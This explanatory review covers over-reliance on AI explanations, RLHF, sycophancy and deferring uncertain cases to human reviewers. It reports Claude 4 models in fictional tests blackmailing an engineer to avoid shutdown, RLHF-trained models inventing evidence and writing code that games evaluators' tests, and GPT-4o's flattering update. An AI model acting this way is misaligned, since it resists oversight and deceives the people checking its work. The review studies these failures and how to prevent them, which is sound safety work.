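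Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs. The amount that an explanation adds is:

P(accept | wrong, with explanation) − P(accept | wrong, without explanation)

The same calculation for correct outputs shows whether the explanation also increased useful reliance. Overall accuracy can hide the difference between useful reliance and accepting everything. If 95% of a model's answers are correct, someone who accepts them all is right 95% of the time but catches none of the errors.

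Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with difficult science and mathematics problems. They assigned 25 people to each of five groups. All had finished high school but probably could not solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The rates for wrong answers are calculated from the paper's reported accuracy figures.

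| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures support this only weakly. Seeing the full trace raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by 2, so it may have informed them. The researchers measured false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this share was highest, at 47%, in the group that saw no explanations. Each group judged wrong answers only about 100 times, so chance could explain differences of up to about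 14 points between groups.

Other studies give better grounds for concern. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) cites several in which people switched from right to wrong answers after reading convincing but misleading reasons. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people tended to trust a model's reasoning when they agreed with its answer, even if the reasoning was flawed. But explanations do not always have these effects. Sun cites one study in which they helped people use AI support more efficiently and another in which some types of explanation increased over-reliance.

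### Reducing over-reliance

Even an accurate explanation can distract people from a mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the price of an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so its predicted price was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula gave estimates closer to this price than people who saw only the prediction.

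The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated every price before they saw the model. This suggests that asking for an independent judgement first helps, although the experiment also changed other parts of the procedure. The fourth experiment tested a different remedy directly by warning half of its 800 participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula did worse again without the warning, but did not differ significantly from the others when they were warned. People who saw the warning also moved further from the model's price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers in the formula had kept people from noticing the odd layout.

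In the experiment, the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. A real product would need a way to detect unusual inputs, and people might be less careful when it gave no warning.

Another option is to show people arguments on both sides. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw these arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, but they also accepted fewer right answers than people who saw the full trace. Designs that make people think before accepting advice can have a similar drawback. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites research in which such designs reduced over-reliance but didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the model.

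An explanation is more useful if it makes the answer easy to check. Lim and colleagues cite findings that explanations help only when people can verify the answer, and that people verify it only when this takes little effort. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which providing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. For a system that answers questions about documents, a link to the relevant passage may therefore be better than a longer argument.

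### How many people to test

Suppose people choose between two options, so that guessing gives 50%, and the developer wants to detect a true accuracy of 60%. By convention, the test should have a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The number of independent answers needed is:

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

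With p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.6, the required number of answers is [(0.980 + 0.412) / 0.1]², or about 194. Comparing two explanations takes more answers because both scores are uncertain. If people score 50% with one and 60% with the other, each group needs about 388 answers.

Answers from the same person are not independent, since some people are better at the task or more trusting than others. If each person gives m answers, the developer should multiply the total by:

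1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person, which can be estimated from a pilot study. If each person gives 20 answers and ρ is 0.05, the study needs 379 answers instead of 194, from 19 people. If ρ is 0.2, it needs 932 answers, from 47 people.

Researchers can often choose a sample size more simply by giving each person one overall score and using how much those scores vary. In Kim and colleagues' studies, the standard deviation between people ranged from about 16 to 36 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point difference from chance takes (2.8 × 25 / 10)² = 49 people when the standard deviation is 25 points, and 97 when it is 35.

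The study also needs enough different inputs. If a thousand people judge the same four answers, the results may not apply to other answers, because those four may be unusual. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that they needed 86 units per model and 30 answers per unit to detect a 10-point difference between models, and settled on 84 units. In a pilot, Colin and colleagues found that testing more features stabilized a model's score more than collecting more answers about each feature did.

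Researchers have to recruit enough people to allow for unusable answers. Zimmermann and colleagues collected 133,310 answers and kept 76,000. They discarded the rest mainly because people had failed attention checks, answered too quickly or slowly, or taken part more than once. The whole study cost about $12,000, while one of the 50-person studies in *HIVE* cost $70.

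## Training language models on human preferences

People sometimes prefer explanations that do not help them, yet human preferences are a main source of training data for chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people chose. The method suits tasks such as summarising or giving advice, because picking the better of two answers is easier than writing an ideal one. But it trains the model to produce answers that people approve of, and these are sometimes wrong.

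### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. RLHF then takes three steps:

1. Have the model write two answers to the same prompt, and ask a person which is better. Repeat this for thousands of prompts.
2. Train a reward model on the comparisons. It takes a prompt and an answer and produces one number, the reward.
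3. Train the language model to give answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

In step 2, the difference between two rewards gives the predicted chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose a user with a cold asks how to get antibiotics. Answer A explains that antibiotics do not work on colds, and answer B suggests what to tell the doctor. The reward model gives 1.2 to A and 0.4 to B, a difference of 0.8, which means a predicted 69% chance that the rater prefers A. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37, and training slightly widens the gap between the rewards. If the rater chooses B, the loss is 1.17, and training narrows the gap by a larger amount.

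In step 3, the language model's score for giving answer y to prompt x is:

score = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π is the probability that the model now gives this answer, π₀ is the probability before RLHF, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has tripled the probability of answer a, the logarithm is 1.10. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.055 and the score is 1.145. The average of the logarithm over the model's answers is the KL divergence between the new model and the old one. The penalty discourages the model from drifting towards unusual answers, which the reward model was not trained on. Direct preference optimisation, a common variant, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

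A reward is a single number, so it hides how far the raters disagreed. Jafari and colleagues cite a review that found no agreement statistics in most of the methods sections of major RLHF papers. Disagreement matters because step 3 can greatly exaggerate a small majority. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the exact solution to this step:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

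Suppose a model is equally likely to answer in a friendly or a formal style, and 60% of raters prefer the friendly one. A reward model that fits this split gives friendly answers a reward 0.405 higher than formal ones. With β = 0.05, the best-scoring model is about 3,300 times as likely to be friendly as formal. With β = 1, it is 1.5 times as likely, which matches the raters' split. Real training does not reach the exact solution, so the effect is usually weaker, but in the same direction.

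### Performance on unfamiliar inputs

Early studies mostly tested RLHF on the same kind of input as the training data. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, also tested it on other kinds. They trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 64,000 human comparisons and a β of 0.05, and then tested it on news articles. They also tested existing instruction-following models on two new collections, one of varied requests from other sources and one of requests with several steps that often built on each other. GPT-4 was used instead of a human rater to compare each output with a reference answer.

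In every test, the RLHF model beat the reference more often than the supervised model did. This does not necessarily make it more robust, because a model that scores higher everywhere can still lose as much when its inputs change. Both models' scores fell by similar amounts on news articles and on the varied requests, but the RLHF model's score fell much less on the requests with several steps. When GPT-4 compared the two models' outputs directly, RLHF's advantage was about 3.5 percentage points larger on the varied requests than on familiar ones. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF may help more as inputs become less familiar, but only one test set shows this clearly.

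The reward model for summaries carried over well from Reddit posts to news articles. It predicted 75.8% of human choices between summaries of the posts and 71.6% between summaries of the articles. People also agreed with each other less about the news summaries, so the lower figure may not reflect any loss of ability. However, GPT-4's verdicts imitate human preferences, so the experiment shows that gains in approval can carry over to new inputs but not whether the answers were more often correct.

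*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on the error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training samples, so four times as much data would halve the bound. The proof assumes that the reward model is linear and that the training data cover the relevant features. The data may not cover those features for an out-of-distribution input.

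### Loss of variety

Kirk and colleagues also had the summarising models write 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs. After RLHF, the 16 outputs were much more alike in wording and meaning than after supervised fine-tuning. Outputs for different inputs also became slightly more alike, which suggests the model had moved towards one style whatever the input. A third measure, of how often outputs contradicted or implied one another, showed no meaningful difference. Early tests of the instruction-following models also found no meaningful difference, possibly because the measures suit short texts.

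In best-of-16 sampling, the supervised model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Summaries of different posts picked this way were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the supervised model's ordinary summaries. The reward model's scoring alone therefore doesn't explain why summaries of different posts became more alike.

In the experiment, increasing the penalty β made the outputs worse and less varied, although according to the formula it should preserve more variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that supervised and reward-based training affect different kinds of variety, so a developer who cares about variety should measure it after each step. Kirk and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning may be better for writing stories or producing red-teaming test prompts.

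RLHF can also harm calibration. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that language models are often well calibrated before RLHF but may lose this calibration afterwards, as probability shifts towards the likelier answers.

### Training on reasons

Preference training on conversations may not prepare a model to act on its own. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic placed models in fictional dilemmas, such as one where an AI agent could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, and its Claude 4 models sometimes did so. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this mainly to gaps in the safety training. The great majority of the relevant data came from ordinary chat and did not show an agent using tools.

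They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training, mostly supervised fine-tuning, and measured how often it chose the unethical option in three such tests. Data amounts are in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
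| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | 3% |
| The same method with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data, in which the model only talked to a person about that person's problem, was the least like the test. It worked as well as 28 times as much data on dilemmas similar to the test, and the model trained on it also did best on a separate automated audit of misbehaviour. Training on the similar dilemmas had improved test scores without reducing misbehaviour on audits, as developers should expect when a fix covers only the known cases.

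The subject of the advice mattered less than the quality of the answers. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. The rewriting could have changed more than the reasons in the answers, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reasons.

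Kutasov and colleagues used scores from Anthropic's RLHF reward model to select good answers to similar dilemmas. The results were worse than with a language model that simply checked whether the answer avoided the unethical option. They think the reward model was badly calibrated on what good behaviour looked like in these situations. It apparently generalised less well than the reward model that judged news summaries.

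Other work from 2026 shows that alignment training can carry over to new settings, but developers cannot assume it will. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on held-out tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic cautions that such tests are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and that the researchers did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

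### When approval departs from correctness

A rater with only a few minutes cannot check every claim in an answer, and may rely on signs that usually go with quality. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites studies in which people approved flawed answers that were long, sounded assertive or agreed with them. It also cites a study in which a reward model trained on Stack Exchange votes led a language model to write longer answers of lower quality. Relying on these signs causes problems in training because a model can sound more confident or agree more readily even when it cannot find the right answer.

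Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A slight bias among raters can produce a strong one in the model. If 55% of raters prefer an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one, the reward difference is only 0.20. With β = 0.05 and a starting model equally likely to give either answer, the best-scoring model is about 55 times as likely to give the wrong answer as the correct one.

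Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes answers more convincing without making them more correct. For a reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. For a programming task, another model of that size wrote code. The researchers gave 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering three minutes per answer, and gave 10 students with programming experience ten minutes. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

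The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models, and the other on careful judgements of arguments in the same task. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who usually wrote a few simple tests of their own. "Errors" in the table include both wrong answers that people accepted and right answers that they rejected.

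| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Errors before and after | Wrong answers accepted before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so the figures for programming imply that almost all the extra approval went to wrong programs. In the second row, the evaluators did worse after RLHF than if they had guessed, even though they could read the passage.

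Carelessness doesn't explain the result, since readers used the full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the code written after RLHF. On the reading task, the model invented more convincing evidence after RLHF and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, its wrong code became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while a program written before RLHF that the evaluators easily rejected had passed 58.3%.

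When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave correct answers more often, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came mainly from the original reward. The experiment used small models and time limits, and the programming reward was cruder than a trained reward model. The same training may improve correctness more in larger models, but their mistakes may also be harder to spot.

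A developer can repeat the comparison on a smaller scale:

1. Choose tasks with answers that experts have established without a time limit.
2. Collect answers from the model before and after preference training, and hide which is which.
3. Ask people to accept or reject each answer under the same conditions as the usual raters.
4. Compare the change in approval with the change in correctness, and calculate how often people accepted wrong answers.

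### The update OpenAI withdrew

The April 2025 update to ChatGPT shows the same problem in a released product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update, to the model GPT-4o, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

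OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals. The GPT-4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Changing how much each signal counts can reverse which answer wins, even if no single signal is badly wrong. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, and a flattering answer scores 0.3 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.58 to 0.42. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.60 to 0.55.

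Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. The results were good, as one would expect from a model trained partly to earn high ratings. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the model because users seemed to like it. A bias in users' ratings could therefore affect both the training and the user test that should have caught it.

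OpenAI called its explanation of the causes an early assessment. The update also drew on newer data and the model's memory of past conversations, and the company published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unknown how much of the problem came from the ratings. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would block a launch over behaviour problems even when users' ratings looked good.

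### Rubrics and written principles

With a rubric, raters score qualities such as tone and accuracy separately instead of judging only which answer is better. Wen and colleagues suggest that more detailed feedback might be harder to exploit, but they did not test this. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study agreed poorly even though they shared a rubric, with consistent differences of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. A reward model trained on one psychiatrist's scores could therefore learn a different standard from one trained on another's. Jafari and colleagues also note that about 1,000 well-chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialist field. This means a few experts can have a large influence on such a model.

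Written principles give raters and developers a standard other than their immediate reaction, but writing them down is not enough. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April update. The principle had little effect because the weights in training worked against it and no release test measured compliance.

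Kutasov and colleagues put the principles into the training data. They rewrote answers to fit the constitution, and also trained models on documents about it and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. Training on a large collection of both reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefit of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

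Models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from the same information in chat form. Kutasov and colleagues think this is because models get most of their knowledge from documents and mainly learn how to use it from chat. However, the models answered questions about "Claude's" beliefs differently from questions about their own, so they had not fully adopted the character described in the documents. In this method, people contribute the principles and a language model writes most of the training examples.

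### Answers that people can check

Preference training can also make a model's work harder to follow. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the reward did not favour readable code. The model's code became more complex and less modular, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading it. Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could.

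One remedy is to reward answers that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained models on school mathematics problems:

1. Train a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. Train a larger model to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. Train the larger model in a second role to write wrong solutions that fool the verifier.
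4. Retrain the verifier on the new solutions, and repeat.

As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the solutions from step 2. By contrast, training only for correct answers could make solutions harder to check. People also became worse at judging the solutions from step 3, so the same procedure can produce more persuasive errors if the reward favours them. The researchers could separate the two roles because maths problems have known answers. Career or medical advice often has no known answer, and it isn't clear how well the method would work there.

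Evaluators can also get help from another model, which might criticise an answer, write tests for a program or argue the opposite case. Wen and colleagues observe that most studies of such help did not test it on the subtle, misleading errors that preference training may produce.

Examining the model's internal activity has not yet solved the problem either. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that takes this activity as input. This kind of probe separated bad programs from good ones almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model that had become misleading through RLHF. A detector tested only on deliberately trained deception may therefore fail on deception that arises by accident.

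### Putting a preference dataset into words

Raters comparing answers do not have to say why they chose one, so a developer can collect thousands of choices without knowing whether people rewarded accuracy, politeness or bullet points. With newer methods, developers can look for the reasons in the data before training begins.

In *What's in my human feedback?* (2025), Movva and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features that distinguished the answers people chose from those they rejected, and described those features in words. Reddit users liked jokes and informal language, which raters in some other datasets disliked. Chatbot Arena users tended to vote against refusals, sometimes in favour of toxic answers. When the researchers reversed the harmful choices in the training data, the trained model became safer without losing general ability.

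Bhalla and colleagues use a similar search and let the developer use the results to decide what the model should learn. They examined Dolci, a widely used public dataset of preferences. Training on it left a model less robust to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its safeguards) than supervised fine-tuning alone did. Without such a search, a developer might notice the weakness only after attackers had found it.

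They describe four ways to keep a model from learning an unwanted concept:

- Remove or give less weight to training examples in which the concept explains the choice.
- Add an instruction that asks for the concept during training, so that the model links it to the instruction, and leave the instruction out afterwards.
- Adjust the model's internal activity during training so that it already expresses the concept and gains nothing by learning it.
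- Subtract a score for the concept from the reward.

The last method corrects the reward r to r′ = r − λs, where s measures how strongly an answer expresses the concept and λ sets the size of the correction. Suppose a flattering answer has a reward of 1.5 and a flattery score of 0.8, and a candid one has 1.3 and 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the corrected rewards are 1.10 and 1.25, so the candid answer has the higher reward. If λ is too large, the correction might also penalise ordinary politeness.

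To test the four methods, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote 5% of the training data to teach a model unwanted traits, such as overconfidence and avoiding conflict. The methods substantially reduced these traits, although removing individual tokens was less reliable for traits spread through a whole answer. A developer with an ordinary dataset has to find the unwanted traits first, which the researchers didn't need to do because they had planted them.

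When a feature is more common in preferred answers, raters may still have chosen those answers for something else that tends to occur with it, just as crowd workers can name a concept that an image model never used. Developers can test whether the feature mattered by training two small models, one with the feature's influence removed, and comparing their behaviour on prompts that were not in the dataset.

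## Passing uncertain cases to people after release

Even a well-trained model makes mistakes after release. With deferral, the model answers the cases it can probably handle and passes the rest to a person. Researchers have studied this "reject option" since 1970. Deferral can make the whole system more robust without changing the model, but only if people do better on the deferred cases than the model would have.

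### Three ways to defer

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to defer. An input can be ambiguous, like a blurred photograph that might show a cat or a dog, and more training data may not help. Or it can be novel, that is, very different from the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken.

A filter placed before the model compares each input with the training data and sends unusual ones to a person. Developers can add a filter to any existing model, and people can easily see why it flagged an input. But a filter usually misses ambiguous inputs, because it can't detect which familiar inputs are hard for the model.

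A confidence check runs after the model answers and passes the case to a person if the model's confidence is below a threshold. It works with existing models and can catch ambiguous inputs. Some versions train several models and pass on cases where their answers differ.

Developers can also train a model to choose between itself and a person. One way is to train a classifier together with a second model that predicts when the person will be wrong. The system can then keep a case that is hard for the classifier but even harder for people. This requires a specially designed training method, and changing the share of cases passed to people can mean retraining the whole system.

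A model's coverage is the share of cases it answers itself. Accuracy on those cases usually rises as coverage falls, so neither figure means much alone. A model that is 99% accurate at 20% coverage leaves four-fifths of cases to people.

### When review is worth its price

Suppose a model has probability p of being wrong on a case, and a reviewer has probability h. A wrong answer costs C and a review costs r. Releasing the model's answer has an expected cost of p × C, and deferring costs r + h × C. Deferral is therefore cheaper when:

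p × C > r + h × C, or p > h + r / C

If an error costs 100, a review costs 2 and the reviewer errs 5% of the time, deferring a case costs an average of 2 + (0.05 × 100) = 7. The model should defer when its chance of error is above 7%, that is, when a well-calibrated confidence score is below 93%.

The table applies these prices to 1,000 cases. The model has a 1% chance of error on 900 of them and a 30% chance on the other 100.

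| Policy | Cost of the 900 easy cases | Cost of the 100 hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 900 | 3,000 | 3,900 |
| Review the hard cases | 900 | 700 | 1,600 |
| Review everything | 6,300 | 700 | 7,000 |

Reviewing everything is the most expensive policy because the reviewer makes more errors than the model on easy cases. h should also be estimated from the cases the reviewer will receive. If the reviewer errs on 25% of the hard cases, reviewing them costs 2,700, and the saving over no review falls from 2,300 to 300.

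*The Science of Rejection* (Sayin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) derives a similar threshold and points out that calibration matters mainly near it. If the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the model reports 85% or 99.9% confidence. A model can therefore have a good average calibration score and still defer the wrong cases. Instead of relying on the formula, developers can try different thresholds on labelled cases and choose the one that costs least.

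Some organisations may find it easier to name an acceptable error rate than a price for each error. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a method for them. Experts evaluate a sample of the AI's answers, and the developer uses the results to set a rule that releases as many answers as possible while controlling the error rate among them.

### Errors that the threshold misses

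Reviewers never see confident errors, because the model rates them as unlikely to be wrong. A random audit of released answers shows how common these errors are. If 300 randomly chosen answers contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%.

Auditors should not see the model's confidence. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), people corrected boxes that a model had drawn on images. Those who could see the model's uncertainty edited the low-uncertainty boxes less often than those who could not. This saves effort if the uncertainty estimates are reliable, but it leaves errors in those boxes if they are not.

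A model's confidence can also become unreliable when the inputs change. A developer can detect this by labelling a sample from each new source and comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy, especially near the threshold.

*Improving the Efficiency of Human-in-the-Loop Systems* (Jakubik, Weber and colleagues, 2023) shows how badly a system can handle unfamiliar inputs. The researchers trained a model on ten categories, such as cars and aeroplanes, then mixed in pictures of clothing, handwritten digits and house numbers. Software for detecting unfamiliar inputs sent 73% of the images to a simulated reviewer who never made mistakes, but overall accuracy was still only 75%. All the errors must have come from the 27% of images that the model labelled itself, so it got more than 90% of those wrong. Most of these errors were probably on unfamiliar images that the detector had missed, for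 which the model had no correct label.

### Errors that reviewers share or add

Passing uncertain cases to people helps little if they fail on the same cases as the model. Developers can measure this by giving reviewers a sample of cases the model got wrong, without showing them its answers, and counting how many the reviewers get right.

The overlap depends on the task. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, compared people with 13 image classifiers on small photographs. The classifiers were more accurate overall (84.5% to 90%, compared with about 82% for people) and tended to make the same mistakes as each other. People made different mistakes and did better than the classifiers where the classifiers had low confidence. However, the classifiers also did worse on photographs that people found difficult.

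Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a less favourable pattern on harder questions. On the 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, it was right 37.7% of the time and people 28.4%. At the prices used above, releasing the model's answer would cost about 62 per question on average and deferring about 74, so low confidence alone is not a sufficient reason to defer.

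The mix of cases in the queue can also affect reviewers. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. When set to defer about 10% of all cases, the methods deferred 38% to 48% of those in the rare class. A model trains on few examples of a rare class, so its predictions for that class are often uncertain.

The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". People identified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also dropped when those were the majority. People did not become less accurate over the session, so fatigue is an unlikely cause. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more even mixture and began to doubt themselves after a run of identical answers, but this explanation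 comes from an exploratory analysis.

Earlier research on airport screening and mammograms found the opposite problem, that people miss rare targets. Reviewers' accuracy therefore has to be measured separately for each class, using hidden cases with known answers. These cases can also help reviewers improve. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a field experiment in which labellers missed fewer rare cases when they received feedback on a balanced set of cases with known answers. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that the mix of classes may be uneven.

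### Too many deferred cases

A change in the inputs can also overload reviewers. Suppose a service handles 10,000 cases a day and defers 10% of them. At two minutes each, the 1,000 reviews take about 33 hours. If unfamiliar inputs raise the share to 20%, the same staff must either spend only one minute on each case or let a backlog grow. The service's operators can detect the overload by tracking the number of deferred cases and the waiting time. They can check whether reviewers have become less accurate by including cases with known answers, without telling reviewers which ones they are.

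Reviewers may make more errors when they work faster. If their error rate rises from 5% to 15%, the threshold in the cost rule rises from 7% to 17%, so the model should pass on fewer cases. If reviewers can't handle every case above the threshold, they should start with those where review is expected to save the most.

Jakubik and colleagues reduced later review work by using the reviewers' answers to train an extra model for each new kind of image. They added each model to the system once its accuracy passed 95%. With the best method for assigning images to models, the share of images sent to people fell from 73% to zero and overall accuracy rose to 92%. But the simulated reviewer gave perfect labels, and the new kinds of image were very different from each other. A real system that sent no images to people would also have no reviewer to notice the next new kind.

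### Whether people and models do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results on how well people and AI perform together, from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

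Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with an AI beat either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one study, the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People classifying bird photographs scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People identifying fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

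This is weak evidence about deferral, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, whereas with deferral the model decides most cases alone. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but far too uncertain to establish a benefit.

The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Results were better where people and AI did separate parts of the work, though these studies may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked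 only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

Xu and colleagues tested deferral directly, using answers from more than 420 people to questions about knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and the majority answer of a few people scored 49.9%. The best confidence-based rule for choosing between them scored 69.3%. That is about four more correct answers than GPT-5-mini alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

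People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so choosing perfectly between their answers would have given a score of about 78%. The rule could not find these questions because the model's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers. On the deception questions, confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The participants were not specialists, and experts might have added more. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that a simple combination of people and models beat either alone on photographs, where the two were closer in accuracy.

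### Approving without checking

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of it in aviation and AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and notes that the bias varies in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

Xu and colleagues showed people a model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for questions on which it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly, but by 5.3 points, which was not significant, on those it had answered incorrectly. This suggests that the answers and explanations mostly led people to adopt correct answers and did little to help them catch errors.

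A model's suggestions can influence experts even when they catch the wrong ones. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), 18 clinicians noticed most of the wrong labels that a model had filled in, but they added fewer labels of their own. An approval rate would not show this drop, because it covers only the labels the model suggested.

These were experiments, and reviewers who approve outputs all day may behave differently. A developer can test reviewers by hiding known wrong answers in the queue and counting how many they approve. Some reviewers should work on the same cases without seeing the model's answer, to detect omissions. Hiding the answer may be sensible for all deferred cases, since it is already known to be uncertain. Pesenti and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing people the model's prediction biased their answers towards it.

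### Returning corrections to training

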